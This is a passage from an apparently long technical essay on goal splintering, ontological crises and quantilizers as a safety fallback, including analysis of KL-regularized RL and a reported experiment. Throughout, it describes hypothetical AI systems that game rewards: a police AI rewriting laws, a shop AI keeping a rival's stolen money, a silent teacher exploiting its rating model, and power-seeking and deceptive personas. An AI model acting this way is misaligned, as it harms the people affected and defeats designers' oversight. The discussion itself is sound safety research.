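Holtman's own example shows how a test for splintering can miss a failure. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs learns to go by colour, so it labels a white cat "dog". Its features and probabilities are the same as before, so there is no refinement to examine. Armstrong describes a different detection problem in AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns probabilities to all computable hypotheses about its observations. When AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics, it shifts probability from some programs to others, as it does after any other observation,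 so nothing in its algorithm marks this shift as unusual.

Other changes become apparent only after the agent has acted on the failed term for some time, and the agent's own actions may have caused the failure. Armstrong imagines an AI police officer that learns to enforce the law while the law is outside its control. If it becomes powerful enough to influence legislation, it can improve its enforcement record by changing what is illegal, and "enforcing the law" no longer means what it did in training.

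The quantilizer's bound covers only the choices it makes as a quantilizer. Suppose the shop AI from the earlier example makes thirty choices of the same kind before it notices that its goal has failed, and the hidden damage adds up. By then, a maximizer would have done 30,000 units of hidden damage, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have done at most 30 in expectation. This is a good reason to quantilize from the start and raise q when the goal splinters, although the owner earns lower profits in the meantime.

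Switching late can also preserve the harm already done. For example, the shop AI might discover its mistake just after emptying the rival's bank account. In its position, nine people in ten would return the money and one in ten would keep it. If the agent still ranks actions by money, keeping it comes first, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always keeps it, whereas an agent that imitated people would return it nine times out of ten. The quantilizer's choice is within the bound because the base distribution is no longer safe in the situation the agent has created. If keeping the money does 1,000 units of damage, k is now 100 and k/q is 1,000.

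### Four substitutes for the failed ranking

The same example shows a logical problem with the whole idea. The agent turns to a quantilizer because it can no longer trust its goal, but a quantilizer starts by ranking actions according to that goal. The bound k/q still holds, but if the ranking is unrelated to what people want, the agent may multiply the hidden cost by up to 1/q and gain nothing. The agent therefore needs either another source for the ranking or a q of 1.

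Suppose an AI answers complaints for a company. Its goal was the sum of customer happiness and staff time saved. Its old model had a single feature for happiness, but its new model distinguishes a customer's survey rating from the customer's mood, and the two can differ. The table gives the total score of each of the AI's four possible actions under the two readings of "happiness", followed by the score for time saved alone.

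| Action | γ | Total, happiness as rating | Total, happiness as mood | Time saved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer vouchers for top ratings | 0.1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Work through the problem | 0.2 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Send the standard reply | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Close the complaint unanswered | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent could use φ to translate its old utility into its new world model. If φ treats a good rating and a good mood as half of happiness each, the translated score is the average of the two totals: 6 for vouchers, 5.5 for working through the problem, 4 for the standard reply and 3 for closing the complaint. At q = 0.1, the agent offers vouchers every time. But the weights come from how well the two models fit together, and small changes in them can change the agent's choice. With 60 percent of the weight on mood, the agent would work through the problem instead.

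**The terms that still refer.** "Staff time" means the same thing in both models, so the agent could rank its actions by time saved and ignore happiness. It would then close every complaint unanswered. Dropping a failed term turns the harm it used to capture into hidden cost, so the designers' old estimate of k no longer applies. For example, a delivery AI might drop the term "person" and rank its trips by speed. If human drivers injure someone on one delivery in 10,000, the bound at q = 0.1 allows the AI to injure someone on up to one in 1,000.

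This substitute is safer if the surviving terms cover what people most want to protect. Designers could prepare by writing part of the goal in terms that are unlikely to fail. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman advises defining the reward only over sensor readings and motor commands, and keeping these symbols through every refinement. De Blanc's objection to goals about an agent's own inputs applies here too.

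**Agreement among readings.** The agent could also keep only the actions that rank high on every reading. Offering vouchers fills the top tenth by rating, and working through the problem fills the top tenth by mood, so the agent has to widen the lists before they overlap. If it takes the top 30 percent of each, only working through the problem is on both lists, and the agent does that every time. The action is then five times as likely as under γ, so the expected hidden cost is at most 5k, below the limit of 10k at q = 0.1.

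Safety also requires widening the lists. If the actions that appear on every list have a total base probability of r, sampling from them gives a limit of k/r. If two readings rank actions independently, their top tenths share only a hundredth of the base distribution, which raises the limit from 10k to 100k. To keep a tenth of the distribution, the agent has to accept the top 32 percent on each reading. Its actions then average the 84th percentile on each reading, compared with the 95th for a single ranking. With ten independent readings, it has to accept the top 79 percent on each, and the average falls to the 60th percentile.

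If two readings rank the actions in opposite orders, the overlap is the middle tenth. The agent then does no better than the average person on either reading, yet the hidden cost may be ten times as high as if it had imitated people, so it should stop ranking and imitate. This gives Armstrong's rule a more definite basis, because an agent gains less from a small q the further the readings diverge. In slides for a talk, Armstrong mentions a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, who could serve all three loyalties at once while Yugoslavia lasted but would have found few ways to do so after it broke up.

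The agent also needs the right list of readings. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong discusses images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, where both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve within a digit could also be used to classify the images. Which features are worth separating depends on which ones the AI has seen vary independently. Commenting on a related benchmark that asks for two classifiers, Holtman suggested that preparing for every possible split might require more than two. A reading missing from the list has no influence on the choice. If the complaints AI had not considered mood, it would have ranked vouchers first.

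**No ranking.** At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution. It sends the standard reply half the time, and its average total is 4.7 on the rating reading and 3.9 on the mood reading. Both totals are worse than for working through the problem, but better than for closing every complaint, which is what the agent does if it ranks by time saved, the part of the goal that remained. The expected hidden cost is at most k.

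### Empty terms and split terms

The agent can use all four substitutes when a term has split. When a term is empty, it has no candidate readings, so the agent cannot look for actions on which they agree. A high score carried over by φ also no longer indicates that an action does anything the designers wanted. The agent can then use only imitation and the terms that still refer, if the goal has any.

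An agent that looks only for disagreement between candidates can also miss empty terms, because an empty term has no candidates. Armstrong's measure has the same weakness. If no simple reward fits the old examples well, all the weights f(r) are small, and the measure can stay near zero when the goal has failed most completely. One version of his definition avoids this by counting a reward as splintered whenever it lacks a unique natural extension, whether it has none or several. An agent that relies on the measure would also need to test whether any candidate fits well enough to be worth pursuing.

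If an agent's goal was a single term and that term turns out to be empty, the agent has nothing to rank by. It can only imitate, so its behavior depends entirely on the base distribution.

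## Base distributions written in the terms of an old world model

Designers have to describe the actions in a base distribution before they can give them probabilities. If they use the old world model to do this, the discovery that breaks the agent's goal may also break its fallback. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, asks where "trusted" distributions would come from. MIRI also warns that the results of quantilization depend strongly on how the designers specify the base distribution, γ.

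### What γ assigns probabilities to

The definition of a quantilizer works for any set of options. Designers could define γ over motor commands, actions described in words, plans, or policies, which specify how to act in each situation. Their choice determines how much of γ the agent has to translate when its world model changes.

| γ ranges over | Example | What needs translation |
|---|---|---|
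| Motor commands | Turn the second joint by five degrees | Nothing, if the agent keeps the same body |
| Described actions | Give the patient the drug | "Patient" and "drug" |
| Plans | Heat the metal until the phlogiston has left it, then weigh it | Each step and the stopping condition |
| Policies | If the patient has a fever, give the drug with probability 0.8 | The condition as well as the action |

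Motor commands keep their meaning when the world model changes, because a joint turns by five degrees whatever physics the agent believes in. But the frequencies of people's movements alone are useless as a base distribution. A surgeon's cut is safe because of where the patient is lying, so γ has to give the probability of a movement in a particular situation. Designers could define situations by raw sensor readings, which also keep their meaning. However, no long sequence of readings occurs twice, so the agent must use its world model to judge which past sequences resemble the present one.

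People also have different bodies from most machines. A forklift cannot copy a warehouse worker's muscle movements, so its designers have to record that the worker lifted a pallet and then find the forklift's equivalent. γ therefore depends on descriptions of actions even when its final output is a motor command.

A less obvious problem arises when the two models' time steps differ in length, and de Blanc leaves open how to relate such models. Suppose people sound a fire alarm with 1 percent probability in any hour, and the new model works in minutes. An agent that copies the 1 percent to each minute will sound the alarm in 45 percent of hours.

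### Carrying a base policy through the translation map

De Blanc uses the map φ only to translate a utility function, but the same averaging can translate a policy. If γ(a | s) is the probability that people take action a in the old state s, the translated probability in a new state t is

γ′(a | t) = Σₛ φ(s | t) γ(a | s).

De Blanc's corridor has five cells, but the agent believed it had four. φ divides the new middle cell almost equally between old cells 2 and 3. Suppose people move right with probability 0.8 in old cell 2 and 0.6 in old cell 3. The translated policy then moves right in the middle cell with probability 0.503 × 0.8 + 0.496 × 0.6, or about 0.70.

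The old records do not determine what people really do in the middle cell, though the translated policy looks reasonable. People were actually walking in a five-cell corridor. Suppose they spent equal time in each of the three inner cells, and observers who thought the corridor had four cells recorded half of the visits to the middle cell under cell 2 and half under cell 3. The recorded frequencies of 0.8 and 0.6 are then consistent with any true frequency between 0.4 and 1 in the middle cell. If people always move right from that cell because it has a hole on its left, the translated policy still steps left 30 percent of the time.

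Fitting φ better would not solve this, because φ is fitted without using human behavior. Designers could add a term that compares the translated policy with what people do in the new states, but this would require records of that behavior, and with those records they could build γ without the translation.

Averaging can also produce behavior that nobody would choose. Suppose doctors treat one disease with ten days of one drug and another with ten days of a second drug. The agent's new model includes a condition that φ maps to each disease with probability one half. If the agent draws from γ′ every morning, it picks one of the two drugs at random, with equal odds, and only one patient in 512 gets a full course of either. The agent can avoid this by drawing an old state once and following the policy for that state to the end. This works only if one of the two treatments suits the new condition.

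### When one action becomes many

A model change can split actions as well as value terms. Suppose a medical AI's old model has two actions for a cancer patient, "watch" and "treat", and doctors choose each half the time. The new model distinguishes 99 kinds of treatment but keeps watching as a single action. The agent now has 100 actions and needs a probability for each.

If the agent gives the options equal probabilities, it watches 1 percent of the time and treats 99 percent of the time. Its caution now depends on how finely its model describes each option, even though nothing about doctors or patients has changed. For example, an expert who catalogues a hundred ways of poisoning someone makes poisoning more likely under γ.

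Weighting actions by the length of their descriptions has a similar defect. Suppose each additional bit in an action's description halves its probability. If a new world model's vocabulary shortens a plan's description by 20 bits, the plan becomes about a million times as likely.

A better rule keeps the total probability of each old action and divides it among the new versions of that action. In the cancer example, "watch" keeps its probability of 0.5, and each of the 99 treatments gets 0.5/99, or about 0.005. Reinforcement learning researchers use this kind of construction to carry a policy from a simplified model of a task back to the full one. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues call the result a lifted policy and extend the method to continuous actions in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023).

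In that research the simplified model preserves everything relevant to the reward, so it doesn't matter how the policy divides an action's probability among its versions. An agent in an ontological crisis cannot assume this. MIRI imagines an AI that lowers cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common, and suggests that a quantilizer would be less likely to do so because such a bizarre scheme has low probability under γ. But suppose one of the 99 new treatments shrinks tumours by giving the patient another fatal disease. In the old model it was simply a treatment, so an even division gives it a probability of 0.005, although doctors never use it. If the agent ranks actions by tumour size and q is 0.1, it gives this treatment to one patient in twenty.

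Models of human choice have had the same problem. A common one, the Boltzmann model, makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its reward, so adding near-copies of one option lowers the probability of the others. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this by asking people to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5 percent chose the left. A second group had the same route on the left and three similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 percent of this group would go left, but 41 percent did.

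The second group had only 37 people, so the drop from 47.5 to 41 percent could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 41 and 23 percent was statistically significant. People evidently do not spread their choices evenly over however many options a modeller lists. Bobu and colleagues propose reducing each option's weight according to how many similar options surround it. An agent could apply the same correction to γ, but it would have to measure similarity by some set of features, and if the old features fail to distinguish a cure from a fatal infection, the correction will too.

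### Random choice from a uniform base

The problem with equal probabilities is most serious when γ ranges over outcomes. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over the outcomes they can bring about. Suppose a set B of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller set A. They prove that, among all the ways of rearranging any utility function's values among the outcomes, for each one that makes the quantilizer more likely to choose from A than from B, at least n make it more likely to choose from B.

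Their simplest example is Pac-Man with three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. The last two require staying alive, so the set of outcomes in which Pac-Man survives contains two copies of the set in which he dies. Suppose the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A quantilizer with q = 1/3 picks the best outcome, so Pac-Man survives under four of the six orders and dies under the other two. With q = 2/3, it picks one of the best two at random, so death is never more likely than survival under any order.

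Survival is harmless in Pac-Man, but the same counting argument applies to an agent that can reach many more outcomes by gaining resources or preventing people from switching it off. Maximizers, satisficers and agents that take the best of several random draws also have this tendency. Randomness alone therefore does not make a quantilizer safe. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. With a uniform distribution over outcomes, most of the apples may be rotten.

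Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination, because reaching any destination requires keeping control of the car. An agent that picked motor commands uniformly at random would only twitch. Turner and Tadepalli consider tendencies over actions less worrying than tendencies over outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

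Their theorem does not cover a γ that reflects human behavior, because people's actions are far from uniform over outcomes. The quantilizer's safety comes from the fact that most people do not try to take over anything on a normal day. An agent discards this information about human behavior if it responds to a new world model by spreading γ evenly over the newly distinguished outcomes. The finer model may also raise n, if most of the detail it adds concerns outcomes in which the agent has kept its options open.

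### Situations and actions the old model left out

Some parts of the new model may have no counterpart in the old one. With de Blanc's map, γ′ still supplies some behavior there, even for a situation unlike any that people have faced. Armstrong's function p is undefined there, so the agent can at least tell where it has no base distribution.

A quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability in its base distribution. This is safe in one respect, but the best response to a discovery is often something people did not do beforehand. Before the germ theory of disease, surgeons rarely sterilized their instruments. Suppose they sterilized them in one operation in 10,000. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer that understood germs but took its base distribution from those surgeons would sterilize its instruments in at most one operation in 100.

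Taylor describes a version of this problem that arises even when the world model doesn't change. A person and an AI can both solve a Sudoku, but the AI cannot solve it the way a person would. If the AI learns to imitate the grids that people fill in, its imitations will usually contain mistakes. A quantilizer that uses these imitations as its base distribution will hardly ever solve the puzzle unless q is extremely small.

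The example accompanies a family of agents that interpolate between imitation and maximization. Each agent chooses a distribution P over actions to maximize

λ E_P[U] − D_α(P‖γ),

where λ sets the weight on utility, and D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions:

D_α(P‖γ) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_{a∼P}[(P(a)/γ(a))^(α−1)].

As α approaches 1, this becomes the Kullback-Leibler penalty discussed earlier. As α goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P(a)/γ(a), and the best choice of P is a quantilizer. Values in between give intermediate agents. Taylor notes that such an agent might solve the Sudoku but is not guaranteed to do so in a human way, because it can make some grids far more likely than a quantilizer would.

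Changing α does not remove the underlying problem. If the imitation produces the correct grid once in a million attempts, any agent that solves the puzzle half the time makes that grid 500,000 times as likely as under γ. The limit on its expected hidden cost is then at least 500,000k. A limit this high hardly matters for a Sudoku, where the correct grid harms nobody, but it matters a great deal if the rare action is an untried medical procedure.

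Designers might add the missing actions to γ by hand and give each a small probability. The agent could then sterilize its instruments as often as necessary, but the added probabilities would not be based on any record of human behavior.

### How translation weakens the bound

Taylor's bound of k/q assumes that the agent samples from the same distribution for which the designers established k. For a translated distribution, the proof needs an additional step, which the bounds below supply. These bounds are not in Taylor's work.

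Describe people's actual behavior in the new model's terms and call this distribution γ. Let γ′ be the translation the agent uses, and suppose that γ′ gives no action more than M times its probability under γ. The quantilizer samples from γ′, so its probability of taking action a, Q′(a), is at most γ′(a)/q. Therefore

Σₐ Q′(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ γ′(a) c(a) ≤ (M/q) Σₐ γ(a) c(a) ≤ Mk/q.

The limit on the expected cost grows in proportion to M, the largest factor by which the translation exaggerates an action's probability. If doctors give the fatal treatment to one patient in 100,000, and an even division raises this to 0.005, M is about 500. If doctors never give it, no finite M exists, so there is no limit on the expected cost. The same is true of any action that the designers add by hand and people never take.

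Designers can recover a limit if they know that no action costs more than some maximum C. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the amount of probability the translation has put in the wrong place. Misplaced probability adds at most Cδ to the average cost under the base distribution, so the expected hidden cost is at most

(k + Cδ)/q.

The shop AI from the earlier sections had a k of 0.1 and a limit of 1 at q = 0.1. Suppose the translation is 99 percent right but moves one percentage point of probability from "change nothing" to emptying the rival's bank account, which does 1,000 units of hidden damage. With C = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the limit rises from 1 to 101. The agent's expected hidden damage equals this limit, because emptying the account now has a base probability of 0.0101 and the highest score, so the agent does it 10.1 percent of the time.

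The designers would need a δ of at most 0.0001 to keep the limit down to 2. At a δ of about 0.1, the same size as q, the limit is 1,000, which is no better than the worst the agent could do with a single action. A smaller quantile therefore needs a more accurate translation. Testing for this accuracy takes a lot of work. If misplaced probability shows up as recognizable mistakes, designers would have to check about 30,000 random samples from γ′ and find no such mistakes to be 95 percent confident that they make up less than 0.0001 of the distribution.

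An agent with several plausible translations can do somewhat better by giving each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. If the lowest values add up to r before rescaling, and one of the translations is correct, no action ends up with more than 1/r times its true probability. Two translations that agree on 80 percent of their probability give an M of 1.25, so at q = 0.1 the limit rises only from 10k to 12.5k. However, the agent avoids the actions on which its translations disagree most, and these may include the useful ones. The method also fails if every translation makes the same mistake.

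### If only the description has changed

A defender of the fallback can reply that a better theory changes only how people describe the world. Chemists heated metals in the same way, and had the same accidents, whether they thought they were driving out phlogiston or adding oxygen. If γ means "whatever people do", its average harm is a fact about people and does not depend on anyone's theory. Designers can then fix γ by pointing to behavior, much as speakers, in causal theories of reference, fix a word's meaning by pointing to a sample. Behavior is safer to point to than phlogiston because it certainly exists.

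This reply solves the splitting problem when the designers have kept detailed recordings. They can replace the old labels with descriptions of the recordings in the new terms. In the cancer example, they would count how often doctors gave each of the 99 treatments and find no case of the fatal one. In the corridor, they would see that people in the middle cell always move right. Designers who expect their world model to change have good reason to store video, sensor readings and motor commands as well as summaries such as "gave the drug".

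However, even the most complete record reflects someone's idea of what mattered. If a drug turns out to be a mixture of two substances and the hospital kept no samples, nobody can work out which substance each patient mostly received.

The reply also establishes less about k than it seems to. People's average harm may be a fixed fact, but the designers had only an estimate of it, made with the old idea of harm. Surgeons who did not know about germs had no reason to count an infection as damage done by their unwashed hands. If the designers estimated k at 0.1 and the true average was 5, the limit at q = 0.1 was always 50, although they believed it was 1. If "harm" splits into two successors in the new model, the same behavior has two average harms, and the designers have to decide which one the limit applies to.

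New powers also cause problems, because the damage an action does depends partly on what the agent can do afterwards. A person who orders an obscure chemical out of curiosity usually does no harm with it, but an agent that has just learned what the chemical can do might order it with the same probability and then use it.

*The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) gives a toy model of how a power can come to dominate successful plans. An agent builds a Lego tower next to a person. At each step it places a normal brick or a wobbly brick, each with probability 1/4, or does nothing. It also has a 10⁻²⁰ probability of killing the person while placing a normal brick. Kwa considers only the runs in which the agent places N bricks in a row. In these runs, the agent behaves as a quantilizer would if it accepted only successful plans.

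If the agent can use either kind of brick, the chance that it kills the person remains negligible until the tower is about 10²⁰ bricks high. In another version, the person knocks the tower over whenever the agent uses a wobbly brick. Killing the person then doubles the number of bricks the agent can use at every later step, and more than 99 percent of successful 75-brick towers involve a killing. Each step has the same base probabilities in both versions, but in the second, one extremely rare action opens up many more ways to succeed, as an obscure laboratory procedure might after a discovery in physics.

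The example depends on requiring the agent to always succeed. Only about one run in 10⁴² produces a 75-brick tower in the dangerous version, so an agent that always succeeds has a quantile of about 10⁻⁴², and k/q offers no protection. With q = 0.1, killing would remain almost as rare as it is under γ, but the agent would almost never finish the tower. Kwa's warning that a quantilizer is unsafe "if most plans are unsafe" thus applies to the plans that the agent accepts. A discovery can change which plans the agent accepts even if people's behavior stays the same.

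Finally, an average taken over past situations may not hold for future ones. Suppose routine cases involve 0.01 units of harm on average, and one case in a thousand is an emergency that involves 90, so the overall average, k, is about 0.1. If a discovery leads people to send the agent to emergencies one time in ten, the average rises to about 9 and the limit at q = 0.1 rises from about 1 to about 90. This happens even if the agent's base distribution perfectly matches what people do in each kind of case.

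The designers can't record how people behave in a situation that nobody has faced, so they have to predict what people would do and how much harm it would cause. People's ordinary habits are not always safe in a new situation. Some of the first scientists to handle radium treated it much like any other material, and it burned their skin.

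## Learned predictions of human behaviour as the base distribution

Nobody can write down how people behave in every situation an agent might meet, so in practice γ would come from a machine-learning model trained on records of what people did. The model gives probabilities even for situations missing from the records. These probabilities reflect both variation in what people do and the model's uncertainty about how they would act. Taylor's cost bound relies only on the variation, because k is the average harm of what people really do. The model's uncertainty puts probability on actions that perhaps nobody would take.

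### Where the spread comes from

A quantilizer has something to choose from only if several actions have appreciable base probability. A very good predictor of one person may assign nearly all the probability to a single action. If it gives that action 99.9 percent, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will take the action at least 99 percent of the time, whatever U is, and only a q of 0.001 or less could rule it out. A worse predictor would spread the probability more widely, but this would reflect the learning algorithm more than the person.

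The person could act randomly on purpose to help the quantilizer, though it is unclear how to do this usefully. Designers could also vary the starting conditions of the prediction. People often pass over a plan because it never occurred to them, not because they judged it bad. Designers could ask what the person would do if the options came in another order, the room were slightly warmer, or a random word had just come to mind, and then pool the answers. This goes wrong when the altered condition matters to the decision, as temperature does for someone deciding whether to wear a jacket. After a conceptual discovery, designers may not know which conditions matter.

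Another proposal avoids complicated models of humans by giving each action less weight the greater its impact, measured by how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. But the designers then have no record of human behaviour from which to estimate k, and it isn't obvious what they gain over an ordinary optimizer with an impact penalty. The impact measure may also depend on the discarded world model.

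Designers could also predict the behaviour of a randomly chosen member of a large group. The spread in predicted actions would then come from real differences between people, including the few who would do something terrible.

### Sampling from a generative model

Language models already predict the large group of people who wrote their training text. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes prompting one with the statement that a good person wants to accomplish some task and will now describe how. A quantilizer could draw many such descriptions and return one of the best. With a single draw, it is about as capable and as safe as a random good person, so it is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry.

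Drawing more samples makes the system more capable because it reaches outputs that are rarer under the model. Such an output might be the work of a brilliant biologist on their best day, but it might also be the work of a deceptive AI pretending to be one, since a model of human text can represent that character too. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing makes a generative model more powerful only by making it more dangerous. It also takes a lot of compute, because a thousand draws provide only about ten bits of selection, and a larger model might achieve as much with less.

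One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that optimize without any model of human behaviour, on tasks that need only light filtering, and not to make generative models safer. The same commenter thought the trade-off between filtering and safety mattered less than the possibility that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with. Another suggested feeding the system's outputs back into its training, so that the base distribution slowly improves. But each round can make an output up to 1/q times as likely, and these factors multiply, as they do over separate choices. After ten rounds at q = 0.1, an output can be ten billion times as likely as it was at the start.

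Prompting the model also weakens the guarantee. Carey points out that a prompted language model behaves like a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written the prompt. If this probability is one in a billion, the limit on expected hidden cost is already a billion times k before anyone ranks the outputs.

### Penalties on the average and caps on the ratio

Developers often restrain language models with a relative of quantilization. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to obtain more reward, and the reward is usually an imperfect measure of what the developers want. KL regularization adds a penalty, or a fixed budget, for departing from a base policy β, which is typically a predictor of human text. The size of the departure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

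KL(π‖β) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a)/β(a)],

where π is the system's own policy. If an action is impossible under β, it stays impossible under any policy with a finite divergence, and the same is true of a quantilizer.

As the shop example showed, a KL penalty limits rare actions less tightly than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence from the base distribution of at most log 10, or about 2.3 nats (units of natural logarithm). If a harmful action has a base probability of one in a million, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000 times, but an agent limited only to a KL divergence of 2.3 nats can take it about 20 percent of the time.

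Both methods limit how far the agent departs from β, but what matters is how far it departs from the people β is meant to copy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and a predictor gives it a probability of one in a million. The predictor is nearly perfect by the usual measure, KL(person‖predictor). An agent that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does.

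Changing the measure of distance can make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions with the highest expected utility become more likely. This holds even with a perfect copy of the person, and even if the person would never take those actions.

### A theorem about unprecedented situations

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an idealized predictor, ξ, which assigns a weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. A hypothesis whose program is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler hypotheses get more weight. The predictor observes trusted people's actions for a while and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. An agent with a utility function U then takes over, with a limit on its divergence from ξ for the rest of its life.

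An event E is any condition on the history so far, such as "the next action will probably send an email to the White House". It is unprecedented if it has never yet occurred. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, and let h be the history up to the moment when E first occurs. For any value v below the highest expected utility the agent could reach from there, the theorem guarantees a policy π that does better than v and satisfies, in bits,

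KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d.

The constant d covers the code for Bayes' rule, a few conditional statements and a search through possible plans. The third term is harder to interpret, but one can choose v to make the product v·ξ(h) simple.

The proof pairs any program that predicts the person well with a second program that copies it until E occurs and then pursues U almost optimally. The second program is longer by at most Δ, the sum on the right-hand side, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the first program's weight. Before E, the two programs make identical predictions, so data cannot lower the second program's weight relative to the first's. When E occurs, at least 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's total weight is therefore on programs that now pursue U. An agent that follows these programs departs from ξ by at most Δ bits, however long it runs.

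If Δ is 200 bits, the predictor may give this policy a probability of only about one in 10⁶⁰. But if the agent writes a million words, 200 bits averages only 0.0002 bits per word. The agent can also imitate people faithfully until something unprecedented happens, and use all 200 bits then.

More training data hardly helps, because Δ doesn't depend directly on the amount of data. With more experience, the remaining unprecedented events become more complicated, which raises K(E), but the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in a reader's last month with the simplest one in their second month of life. They also note that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

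The theorem shows that a policy can score highly while staying close to the base distribution. For such a policy to be harmful, U must also be flawed, and nearly maximal scores must require something unacceptable, such as seizing control of the reward. The agent must also be clever enough to find such a plan. No real system is an ideal Bayesian predictor, so whether a similar result holds for trained models is an empirical question.

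### The silent teacher

To test this, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available model, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's base policy. A second model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. The teacher had a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, and its network design kept it within that budget.

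The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, which the rating model scored as a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence from Mixtral's predictions came from the first few empty replies. Once both were silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more rewarded turns. A limit of 10 nats was too small for this switch, and the teacher was silent less consistently.

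Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". This frequency corresponds to 10 nats, so the simulated teacher had probably departed further from real people than from the predictor. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the unmodified model's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89 percent of comparisons and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85 percent. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation length without raising the budget, empty replies became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10.

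This result supports one part of the argument, that an agent can, with only a small penalty, push a predictor into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't test the rest of the argument. The theorem's policy is simple because it is optimal, which is not why silence was simple, and the agent could fall silent without anything unprecedented happening first. The result comes from a handful of training runs on one task, where the harm was rudeness.

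In the forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compared the result to adversarial examples, where a small change to an image makes a classifier fail. The commenter suggested also checking whether a summary of the whole conversation looks normal. This might help because, according to a reply in another thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, the KL penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural, and a model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant cheating on its task.

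### What carries over to a quantilizer

The proof shows slightly more than the theorem states, namely that no course of action is more than 2^Δ times as likely under the harmful policy as under ξ. A quantilizer that ranks whole courses of action could therefore follow the harmful policy all the time if its q were 2^(−Δ) or smaller, which is about 10⁻⁶⁰ when Δ is 200 bits. Even the experiment's budgets correspond to quantiles of about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 485 million. At q = 0.1, a quantilizer can make the harmful behaviour at most ten times as likely as the predictor does, so the theorem alone gives much less reason for concern.

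The remaining danger depends on ε, the total probability that the predictor gives to harmful behaviour that people would not show. As with a faulty translation, this error can raise the expected hidden cost by as much as εC/q, where C is the most harm that a single case can do. The theorem gives a lower bound on ε but no upper bound, and many different harmful programs may each add some probability to it.

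Good average accuracy limits ε in familiar situations. By Pinsker's inequality, a predictor whose divergence KL(person‖predictor) is 0.0002 nats has misplaced at most 1 percent of its probability. Developers can estimate this divergence, up to an unknown constant, from how well the predictor does on fresh records. But the estimate applies only to situations like those in the records, and a fallback starts in a different kind of situation.

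A conceptual discovery creates the conditions that the theorem describes. The fallback's trigger is a test that designers have written as code, so "the trigger has just fired for the first time" is an unprecedented event with a fairly short description. Records of people's behaviour before the discovery cannot show whether a person will stay careful afterwards. Training the predictor on people's rehearsals of simulated discoveries would probably help with ordinary errors, but "the first discovery that is not a rehearsal" would still be a simple event that has never happened.

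Making many choices in a row is more dangerous, because the agent's earlier actions affect the predictor's later predictions. Suppose ordinary teachers leave one reply in ten empty, and the predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that this teacher never speaks. An agent that quantilizes each reply separately at q = 0.1, and ranks silence first, is silent every time. Each empty reply is ten times as likely under the hypothesis as under ordinary teaching, so the predictor gives the hypothesis even odds after six empty replies and a probability of 99 percent after eight. Raising q to 1 at this point changes little, since an imitator that uses this predictor would also stay silent. If the agent had instead quantilized the whole conversation once, a long run of silence would have had a probability of about one in 100,000.

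Designers can avoid some of this by labelling the agent's actions in the predictor's input, so that it doesn't treat them as evidence about the person. The agent's actions would still lead to situations that no person had created. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, this remains a limitation of policies that copy demonstrations. A slightly misaligned grasp can produce observations that the demonstrations never covered, which makes the next action less reliable.

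### Predictors that are too certain

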